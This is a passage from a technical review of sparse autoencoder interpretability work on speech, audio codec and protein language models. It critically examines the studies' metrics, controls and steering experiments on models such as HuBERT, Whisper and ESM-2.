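
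If this is right, SAEs should work best for properties that only some recordings have. Pluth and colleagues' latents for Spanish and music fit that pattern. On pitch and voice quality, SAEs should do worse than a few signed or graded components. To test this, the same listeners would need to judge SAE latents, LISE components and principal components. Each question would use speakers of one gender, and the test would include voices from the middle of the range as well as the extremes.

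## Speech, audio and codec models

A speaker embedding summarizes a whole recording in one vector, but most speech models compute a vector for each short slice of sound, called a frame. HuBERT, which learns from untranscribed speech by predicting masked stretches of it, uses 20-millisecond frames, so ten seconds of audio gives 500 vectors. A latent can therefore track brief sounds, such as a vowel or a sneeze, as well as traits that last throughout the recording, such as the speaker's gender.

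Some researchers average the frames into one vector before training an SAE, which favours lasting traits. For example, a latent that is 5 during a 0.4-second laugh and 0 for the rest of a ten-second clip has an average of 0.2. A latent that stays at 0.5 because the speaker is a woman has a higher average, although its peak is a tenth as high.

Averaging the frames of a recording also destroys sparsity. If each frame is a sparse combination of features, xₜ = Dzₜ, then the average frame is D times the average of the codes zₜ, in which a latent is non-zero if it was active on any frame. English has about 40 phonemes (distinct speech sounds), and ten seconds of speech contains most of them. Representing nearly any averaged vector would therefore take nearly every phoneme latent, so an SAE that can use only a few latents per recording has to learn other directions.

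Even without averaging, results depend on whether researchers count frames or clips. A latent active at random on 1 per cent of frames is active at least once in 99 per cent of ten-second clips. In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) looked for speech-specific latents in Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. Between the sixth and seventh layers, the share of these latents fell sharply when they counted clips, but rose from about 2 to 3.5 per cent when they counted frames.

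### Speech sounds and events

In *Interpretable Sparse Features for Probing Self-Supervised Speech Models*, Parra (2025) trained an SAE with 4,096 latents on the last MLP layer of a large HuBERT model, using 762,438 frames of read English. Plots of the ten latents with the highest variance show short bursts of activity, which Parra interprets as latents detecting phonetic events. But the plots mark only the frames on which a latent exceeds its own 99th percentile, which any dimension would do 1 per cent of the time. Neighbouring frames are also similar enough that most dimensions would look bursty when plotted this way.

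The average activation for each class of sound is better evidence. Four of the ten latents were more selective for affricates, such as the "ch" in "church". Three others were active on every class. Parra takes this as a sign that they are polysemantic, but each could also track a single property that these classes don't capture, such as loudness. Parra did not run the same analysis on the 1,024 original dimensions, so it is unclear whether the SAE was needed.

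In a much larger study, Aparin and colleagues trained SAEs on every encoder layer of a small HuBERT and a small Whisper, using about 2,800 hours of speech, music and other sounds. Each SAE maps 768-dimensional embeddings to 6,144 latents, of which an average of 50 are active per frame.

For labels such as "laughter", they searched for a latent and a threshold that picked out the labelled sounds with an F1 above 0.5. They found latents for whispering, laughter, sighs and sneezes, but none that were reliable for breathing or animal sounds. One latent for whispering reached an F1 of 0.6, which is modest for a latent selected by a search over thousands of latents and many thresholds. They don't mention checking it on new recordings.

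Automatic descriptions are harder to get for sound than for text, because a single frame is too short to recognise. Aparin and colleagues joined a latent's active frames into two-second clips, had a captioning model describe each clip, and had GPT-4o mini summarise the captions. This produced plausible labels such as "birds chirping" and "guitar playing". But a latent that responds to the syllable "ba" got the label "a man is speaking", because the captioning model was trained mostly on music and environmental sounds. A vague label may therefore be weak evidence of what a speech latent responds to.

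They also gave a latent a phoneme label if that phoneme was present on more than half of its active frames. On new frames, at least one active latent had the correct label 92 per cent of the time for Whisper and 89 per cent for HuBERT. This test is lenient because it doesn't penalise wrong labels on the same frame. If 50 latents were active and each had one of 39 phoneme labels at random, at least one would be right 73 per cent of the time.

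### Comparison with the original dimensions

In one experiment, Aparin and colleagues compared their latents directly with HuBERT's own dimensions. They trained classifiers on recordings of five people pronouncing letters to distinguish one vowel from the others. One or two latents were enough for high accuracy, but so were one or two of the original dimensions. Because there were more latents than training examples, a good match may also have been easy to find by chance.

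Erasing a vowel was much harder than detecting it. Aparin and colleagues had to delete 1,152 latents, or 19 per cent of the dictionary, until a classifier could barely recognise "A". The classifier continued to recognise the other vowels until they had deleted more than 27 per cent. With a regularised classifier, deleting 160 to 400 latents was enough, fewer than the original dimensions needed, but they distrust that result because regularisation may stop the classifier from using information that is still there. Evidently, one latent can detect a vowel well while hundreds of others also carry information about it.

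Neurons are a harder baseline to beat, as they were for language models. A Mozilla post on Whisper reports that MLP neurons in the smallest model already correspond well to interpretable features, although they are also polysemantic. SAEs found interpretable features in the same model. SAEs may therefore improve on neurons less for sound than for text, but establishing this would require a blind comparison of neurons and SAE latents.

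### Repeatability

To compare two HuBERT SAEs trained with different seeds, Aparin and colleagues matched latents by when they are active, not by their directions. Two latents match if the frames on which both are active make up more than half of the frames on which either is. These are the shares of the 6,144 latents that had a match:

| Test audio | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
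|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 7% | 29% | 48% | 70% | 51% |
| Sound events | 7% | 23% | 37% | 44% | 30% |
| Music | 6% | 25% | 41% | 55% | 37% |

Their summary claim that over 50 per cent of features are consistent across seeds is true only of the later layers, and mostly for speech. Dead latents can't match anything, so the share among live latents may be higher. The low figure for layer 1 is still striking, since they found many of the latents for laughter and whispering in early layers.

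HuBERT and Whisper shared few latents. Even at layer 12, only 180 latents from one had a match in the other. Aparin and colleagues attribute this to differences in the models' training data and objectives, but the low agreement between seeds in some layers must also contribute.

### Averaged vectors

Mariotte and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Make Audio Foundation Models more Explainable*, studied HuBERT and WavLM for speech, AST for general sounds and MERT for music. They averaged each model's frames over recordings of professional singers, then trained TopK SAEs with 2,048 latents, of which between 20 and 512 were active.

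They first tested how well a linear classifier could recognise ten singing techniques, such as vibrato. Using the original embeddings from each model's best layer, accuracy was 82 per cent for AST, 76 for MERT, 73 for HuBERT and 72.5 for WavLM. Accuracy fell little until sparsity became extreme. For AST, it was stable down to about 100 active latents and fell sharply only at 20.

They then predicted acoustic measurements, including pitch, loudness and vocal tract resonances, and computed completeness, which is high when few dimensions are enough to predict a measurement. Completeness was higher for the SAEs than for the original embeddings and rose with sparsity. Prediction accuracy didn't improve, and it fell at the highest sparsity levels.

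The gain in completeness is hard to interpret, partly because wider codes tend to score higher, as with the deepfake detector. A factor spread equally over 50 dimensions scores 0.41 in a 768-dimensional embedding and 0.49 in a 2,048-dimensional code. Mariotte and colleagues also averaged only the ten factors with the highest completeness, which may not be the ten they could predict best. Their regression sets many weights to zero, so a factor it can hardly predict may have one small nonzero weight and a perfect completeness score.

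A neural audio codec compresses sound into a short series of discrete codes and rebuilds the sound from them. Many speech generators produce such codes instead of raw audio. In *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) also averaged the codec vectors of each recording, trained TopK SAEs on the averages and used the latents to predict whether the speaker had a North American or British accent.

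They also split each sparse code in two. The position code records only which latents are active, and the magnitude code lists the activations from largest to smallest without recording which latents they belong to. The table shows F1, averaged over the two accents, for SAEs ten times as wide as the embedding and with the fewest active latents. A classifier that always answered "North American" would score 41.

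| Codec | Active latents | Original vector | Full sparse code | Positions only | Magnitudes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec | 7 | 80 | 60 | 41 | 55 |
| DAC | 52 | 80 | 76 | 70 | 75 |
| Mimi | 26 | 89 | 81 | 80 | 64 |
| SpeechTokenizer | 52 | 92 | 87 | 86 | 69 |

Wang and colleagues treat a small loss of accuracy as a sign of interpretability, and rank DAC and SpeechTokenizer highest. But the classifier combines all the latents, so a small loss shows only that the latents together have kept the information. The ranking may also reflect the number of active latents, which they set in proportion to the width of the embedding. EnCodec had only seven active latents, while DAC and SpeechTokenizer each had 52.

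They conclude that EnCodec and DAC represent accent mainly through the strength of activations, while Mimi and SpeechTokenizer, whose training draws on speech models like HuBERT, represent it mainly through which latents are active. For DAC, a list of 52 numbers with no record of which latents they came from predicts accent almost as well as the full code, and such a list does better than the full code at the other three widths they tried. It is hard to see how such a list could describe pronunciation. The data combine 11 collections, so perhaps some of the accuracy comes from recording conditions that differ between American and British speakers.

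### Changing latents

Whisper sometimes transcribes speech where there is only noise. Aparin and colleagues trained a classifier on SAE latents to predict when Whisper would mistake noise for speech, then shifted the 100 latents with the largest weights in the opposite direction. The share of non-speech clips that Whisper treated as speech fell from 37 to 11 per cent, on average over three collections. Its word error rate on real speech rose only from 5.1 to 5.5 per cent.

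A simpler method finds the steering direction without an SAE. It subtracts the average embedding of the noise clips that Whisper handled correctly from the average embedding of those it got wrong, and steers against the difference. This reduced false detections to 22 per cent, with a word error rate of 5.3 per cent. The SAE therefore seems to help, although on one collection inserting it without steering cut false detections from 51 to 36 per cent.

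No single latent accounts for the effect. Shifting only the top-ranked latent, even by a large amount, barely changed the rate of false detections. Shifting all 100 three times as far almost eliminated false detections but raised the word error rate to 98 per cent, so Whisper's word recognition also depends on the latents that distinguish speech from noise.

In a second codec paper, subtitled *Exploration toward Age, Gender, and Accent Steering*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on individual frames from five codecs. For each pair of groups, such as women and men, they selected the 30 latents most associated with each group. To make a woman's voice sound male, they set the "female" latents to −α and the "male" latents to +α in each frame where those latents were already active, then reconstructed the audio. They used separate classifiers to evaluate the result.

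Gender was the easiest trait to change. Steering lowered the predicted probability of a female speaker close to zero for women's voices in all five codecs, and raised it to nearly one for men's voices in three of them. Older voices became younger in every codec, but making young voices older worked less consistently. Steering from a North American to a South Asian accent had little effect, while the reverse worked better.

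Many of the largest shifts already occurred at α = 0, where the procedure sets both groups' latents to zero. "Female to male" and "male to female" are the same edit at that setting, so these shifts are not evidence of control in a particular direction. If the edit makes American speakers sound less American and British speakers sound more American, it may just remove the cues the classifier uses. The further changes at higher α are better evidence, but for some codecs and traits they levelled off or reversed.

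As a control, Wang and colleagues steered randomly chosen latents in Mimi and found smaller shifts than with the selected latents, especially for gender. Their selection score favours latents that are active on many frames, and steering affects only active latents, so the random latents probably changed far less of the signal. A fairer control would use equally active latents unrelated to the trait.

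Steering changed more than the intended trait. In the two cases they checked, gender and American and British accents, it generally raised the word error rate and lowered predicted sound quality. They conclude that the selected latents don't fully isolate the traits. They report no test of whether changing gender also changed predicted age or accent, which would show more directly whether the traits have separate latents.

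### Sparsity inside a detector

Tahon and colleagues made sparsity part of the model itself, because they trained AASIST with the TopK step already in place. They tested it on ASVspoof5, a collection of real and faked speech in which the training, development and test sets contain different kinds of fakes. These are some of the equal error rates:

| Dimensions in the layer | Active at once | Development set | Test set |
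|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | All | 15.44% | 28.94% |
| 160 | 20 | 19.82% | 26.96% |
| 320 | All | 17.18% | 25.88% |
| 320 | 100 | 17.33% | 31.96% |
| 320 | 50 | 16.44% | 25.57% |
| 320 | 20 | 17.18% | 23.36% |

The best test result, 23.36 per cent, comes from a model with about 95 per cent of its values at zero. Widening the layer accounts for more than half of the improvement over the original detector. The cause of the rest is uncertain, because the same layer did much worse with 100 active dimensions than with all of them active. It is hard to explain why 100 would hurt when 50 and 20 do not, though differences between training runs may be part of the reason.

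The gain in disentanglement by type of fake, described in the previous section, comes from models with 50 active dimensions. At a width of 320, such a model concentrated the information and still detected fakes about as well as the dense model. However, disentanglement was not measured on the most accurate detector. Nine kinds of fake that the detector handled badly were also removed from the test set, leaving seven.

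The advantage of building sparsity in is that the detector's decision depends directly on the sparse dimensions. An SAE added afterwards only approximates the embedding and may leave out something the model uses. But training with TopK produces a new detector, so its dimensions don't explain how the original AASIST works. A classification objective may also favor polysemantic dimensions, as Bricken and colleagues found when they trained a language model with sparse neurons.

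Built-in sparsity also has to suit only one task, whereas an SAE on a general speech model may have to serve many. In *Difference in Task Performance on Sparse Speech Representations*, Peng, Chen and Hain (2026) trained TopK SAEs with five widths and four values of k on three frozen speech models, and used the latents as input for six tasks. With WavLM and the widest SAE, raising k from 32 to 256 cut the phoneme error rate from 6.5 to 4.7 per cent, but lowered speaker identification accuracy from 58 to 53 per cent. Speech recognition also worked best with many active latents, while emotion recognition worked best with few.

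The best setting for each task beat WavLM's dense vectors, though sometimes only slightly. Phoneme errors fell by 10 per cent and speaker accuracy rose by 13 per cent, both in relative terms. However, these are the best of 20 settings on development data, and the latents gave each task's model two to six times as many inputs as the dense vectors did. On wav2vec 2.0, an older speech model, even the best SAE made phoneme recognition 17 per cent worse. Peng and colleagues did not examine what single latents mean, but their results make it risky to judge a dictionary's readability at one value of k, because the setting that best preserves speech sounds may be a poor one for finding latents that track the speaker.

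## Protein language models

Biologists have spent decades recording what the parts of proteins do. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds, and each amino acid in the chain is called a residue. A protein language model treats the chain as text, with one token per residue. Models in the widely used ESM-2 family learn by predicting hidden residues, about 15 per cent of the chain, from the rest. Each layer computes a vector for every residue.

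The curated database Swiss-Prot records which residues form binding sites, short motifs and domains (larger units with their own structure or function). Its curators chose these labels independently of ESM-2, so researchers can check a latent against them without relying on a language model's description or a listener's opinion.

### Matching latents to annotations

Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty on the smallest ESM-2 model, which has 8 million parameters, six layers and 320 dimensions per residue. Each layer has its own SAE with 10,240 latents. They compared the latents with 433 Swiss-Prot concepts on 50,000 proteins:

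1. They rescaled each latent so that its highest activation was 1.
2. They counted a residue as active if its activation exceeded a threshold, and tried five thresholds between 0 and 0.8.
3. They computed precision as the share of active residues that have the annotation.
4. They computed recall as the share of annotated domains with at least one active residue.
5. They combined the two into F1 and kept the threshold with the highest score. A latent matched a concept if its F1 was above 0.5 on half of the proteins and again on the other half.

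Precision counts residues while recall counts domains, and this makes a large difference. One latent activates on two positions in each of the 45 tyrosine recombinase domains in the test half. All 90 of these residues have the annotation, so precision is 1. But the domains contain about 8,200 residues in total, so ordinary recall would be 90/8,200, or 0.011, and F1 would be

2 × 1 × 0.011 / (1 + 0.011) = 0.02

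Counting domains instead gives a recall of 45/45 and an F1 of 1. If the latent had missed nine domains and activated on 30 residues elsewhere, precision would be 72/102, recall 36/45 and F1 0.75.

Counting domains is reasonable, because a latent shouldn't be penalised for being more specific than the annotation, but it means that a high F1 doesn't show that the latent tracks the labelled concept. For example, a latent for two particular positions in a tyrosine recombinase is much narrower than the label "tyrosine recombinase domain". A label can also be narrower than what the latent responds to. Three latents matched the barrel-shaped part of a family of bacterial transport proteins, with F1 scores of 0.998, 0.79 and 0.61. Only the first is specific to that family, while the other two respond to similar barrels in many proteins.

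### Latents against original dimensions

Up to 2,548 latents per layer matched a concept, compared with at most 46 of the original dimensions. The latents matched up to 143 different concepts, while the original dimensions matched up to 15.

The first comparison exaggerates the difference because there are 32 times as many latents as dimensions. The shares are 25 per cent of the latents and 14 per cent of the dimensions. The number of concepts is more informative, but a larger dictionary also has more chances to match each concept. Simon and Zou consider the gap strong evidence of superposition. An SAE with 320 latents would be a useful check, since small dictionaries were about as readable as large ones for language models.

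The comparison also put the original dimensions at a disadvantage. Simon and Zou call them neurons, but they belong to the residual stream, which has no privileged basis. Simon and Zou rescaled each dimension to run from 0 to 1, then applied the same five thresholds. If a dimension's values follow a bell curve that extends five standard deviations each way, a threshold of 0.6 leaves 16 per cent of residues active and the next one, 0.8, leaves only 0.1 per cent. A concept at the negative end can't match at all. They also trained 20 SAEs per layer and kept the one whose latents best matched Swiss-Prot concepts. A fairer comparison would probably narrow the gap between 143 and 15 concepts but seems unlikely to close it.

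Their control with a randomised model is more convincing. They shuffled the values within each of ESM-2's weight matrices and trained new SAEs on the result. None of the latents matched a Swiss-Prot concept, although hundreds matched a single amino acid. In earlier work on language models, SAEs trained on random networks produced many latents with good interpretability scores. The Swiss-Prot test is harder to pass this way because most of its concepts depend on context, so a latent that only responds to a single amino acid won't match them. The control shows that the matches depend on what ESM-2 has learned. Measuring how much the SAE's training adds would require testing a random SAE on the trained model.

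### Matches by chance

Comparing 10,240 latents with 433 concepts at five thresholds gives about 22 million comparisons per layer. If each were a significance test at the 5 per cent level, about 1.1 million would pass by chance. Simon and Zou did not correct for this, but they required a strong match, with an F1 above 0.5. Since recall can't exceed 1, that requires a precision above one third. Suppose a concept covers one residue in 1,000 and a latent is active on 11 residues. At least four of the 11 would have to fall within the concept, and the probability of that is about one in 3 billion if they are scattered at random. Such a match would probably not occur even once in 22 million comparisons, and it would then have to recur in the other half of the proteins.

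Related proteins inherit whole stretches of sequence from a common ancestor, so their residues are not distributed at random. If a latent responds to any pattern shared by one enzyme family, and the pattern lies inside the annotated domain, the latent will match the domain's label whether or not the pattern matters to the domain's function. Simon and Zou split their proteins at random, so close relatives could be in both halves. Their held-out test therefore guards against chance matches but not against matches caused by shared ancestry.

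The annotations are not entirely independent evidence either. A review of the paper on PREreview, a site for reviews of preprints, notes that biologists commonly annotate a protein by searching for similar sequences with a tool called BLAST and comparing their annotations. *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs* (Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues, 2024) argues that ESM-2 also learns from similarities between sequences. A match may therefore mean only that the latent and the database both reflect the same similarity within a protein family.

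### Protein families in a larger model

In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on an ESM-2 model with 650 million parameters and tested whether single latents could identify protein families. For each latent, they found the protein that activated it most strongly and looked up that protein's family in the InterPro database. They measured how well the latent's activation predicted membership of that family, and called the latent family-specific if its F1 was above 0.7 at the best of nine thresholds.

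This makes chance matches far less likely, because each latent has only one candidate label. They also grouped proteins that share at least 30 per cent of their sequence before choosing the test set, so that it would not contain close relatives of the other proteins.

Adams and colleagues' results broadly agree with InterPLM's on what the latents respond to. Many latents were family-specific, especially in the early to middle layers, and others responded to known motifs or domains. However, Adams and colleagues don't report how many of the original dimensions were family-specific, or how many latents would be family-specific in a randomised model, so the two studies can't be compared on how much the SAE improves on the embedding.

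Both studies also found latents that were more specific than the usual biological categories. Adams and colleagues found separate latents for the start of an alpha helix (a spiral stretch that occurs in most proteins), for helices buried inside the protein and for helices of a certain length, but no single latent for alpha helices in general. One latent activates strongly on the central helix of beta-lactamases, a family of enzymes, and only weakly on similar helices in other proteins. We would expect this from a sparsity objective, which favours combined latents, such as one for "blue square". Family-specific latents also became more common with lower k and larger dictionaries, so their number depends partly on choices made in training.

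Matryoshka training might restore the general latents. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applied it to an ESM-2 model with 3 billion parameters, and it preserved the model's predictions at least as well as L1 and TopK designs did. That result alone doesn't show that a general "helix" latent reappeared, and such a latent may not exist. The forum post *weird features in protein llms the gram lens* suggests that a helix is represented by a pattern that repeats along the chain, in which case no single direction would capture it.

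### Significant matches and strong ones

Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026), in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, corrected for multiple tests. They trained new SAEs on the smallest ESM-2 and asked whether the shape of the protein around a residue predicts a latent's activation. For each latent, they trained a classifier on 44 measurements of the surrounding 21 residues, such as how sharply the chain bends and which amino acids it contains. They scored each classifier by PR-AUC, which is roughly its average precision across all levels of recall. Random guessing scores about 0.01, because a typical latent is active on about 1 per cent of residues.

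They shuffled the active residues within each protein 100 times to see what chance would produce. They then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to keep the expected share of false discoveries among the significant results below 5 per cent.

At layer 4, shape significantly predicted 93 per cent of latents. But 82 per cent of these had a PR-AUC below 0.3, and only 6 per cent scored above 0.6. A latent can be significantly related to a shape and still be inactive on most examples of that shape, so the 93 per cent figure does not measure how many latents have an accurate label.

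The test is also less strict than it may appear. With this correction, the cutoff for each latent's p-value is 5 per cent times the share of latents that pass. When 93 per cent pass, the cutoff is 0.046, barely below the uncorrected 0.05. Shuffling also breaks up runs of neighbouring active residues. Helices and other structures form runs too, so real activations can overlap with them by chance more than shuffled ones do. Sliding each latent's activations along the chain would be a better control because it would keep the runs intact.

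The F1 expected by chance also depends on which proteins are in the sample. For labels that apply to whole proteins, Setlur and colleagues found that shuffled data typically gave an F1 of about 0.5, which is what we would expect if half the sampled proteins have the label and a random half activate the latent. If only one protein in 1,000 belongs to a family, a random latent's F1 is at most about 0.002. The F1 of 0.7 that Adams and colleagues required is therefore far above chance for most families, but it would be much less impressive if half the sampled proteins had the label.

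Setlur and colleagues also found that latents with the same label often respond to different things. Four latents matched the InterPro entry "Histidine kinase/HSP90-like ATPase domain", but each was active on a different part of the domain, usually with no overlap.

Their SAEs were not very sparse. On average, 252 latents were active per residue at layer 4 and 727 at layer 6, although the embedding has only 320 dimensions. Any 320 independent directions can reconstruct such an embedding exactly, so a code with 727 active latents puts little pressure on the SAE to find meaningful directions. Interpreting a residue's whole vector latent by latent would also be impractical. Newer SAEs can be much sparser. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes an SAE that uses 64 of its 16,384 latents to represent a 2,560-dimensional embedding from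 a model with 6 billion parameters.

### Latents without an annotation

InterPLM labels fewer than 20 per cent of its latents with Swiss-Prot concepts. An unlabelled latent could represent something that biologists know but haven't recorded, something they haven't discovered, or a statistical pattern with no biological role. It could also be polysemantic.

Some missing labels are clearly omissions from the database. One InterPLM latent activates on a conserved position in the Nudix box, a motif found in certain enzymes. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the annotation, and InterPro lists a Nudix motif for the remaining protein. Latents can therefore help curators find missing labels, but the PREreview reviewers ask whether a BLAST search would have found this one anyway. Other labels are missing because identifying a motif takes a lot of laboratory work. *MotifAE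 Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that the main database of short motifs in complex organisms had only about 350 entries in 2025. The lack of a label is therefore weak evidence that a latent is meaningless.

Simon and Zou also had Claude describe 1,200 latents and predict each one's maximum activation in new proteins. The median correlation with the true values was 0.72, and a latent's correlation was largely unrelated to how well it matched a Swiss-Prot concept. Many unlabelled latents therefore seem to have some describable pattern. But Claude could see each protein's name, family and function, and it predicted only one value per protein. A description could score well by naming the right family without identifying what the latent responds to within the protein.

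A latent can be useful for prediction without anyone knowing what it means. Adams and colleagues found one that helps predict whether a protein is located in the cell membrane and is mainly active on long runs of the amino acid alanine. They suggest that it could reflect biased training data, a flaw in the SAE or ESM-2, or an undiscovered mechanism. Only an experiment on real proteins could establish that such a mechanism exists.

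Intervening on a latent can show how the model uses it. Simon and Zou tested three latents that respond to glycine repeated at every third position, as in collagen. Raising these latents on one glycine made ESM-2 more likely to predict another glycine three positions later. Latents for glycine in general affected only the position where they were changed. This is good evidence that the three latents represent the repeat and not just the amino acid, although the repeat is one of the simplest patterns in protein sequences.

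Laboratory measurements provide a test that doesn't depend on the databases. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* reports that mutations do more damage to a protein's function when they silence annotated latents at more positions. This suggests that the latents track something relevant to the protein's function. It is weaker evidence that their specific labels are correct, since a mutation that greatly changes the embedding might silence many latents whatever they represent.

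A label should also be accurate on new data. The developers of Evo 2, a similar model for DNA, reported a latent for prophages, which are viruses embedded in bacterial genomes. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for detecting prophages, tested this latent on other genomes. In some it was active cleanly on the prophages, but in others it was noisy or active elsewhere. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.64 with the true prophage labels, compared with 0.68 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's embeddings. That is impressive for a single latent, but someone who looked only at the genomes where it worked well would trust its label too much.
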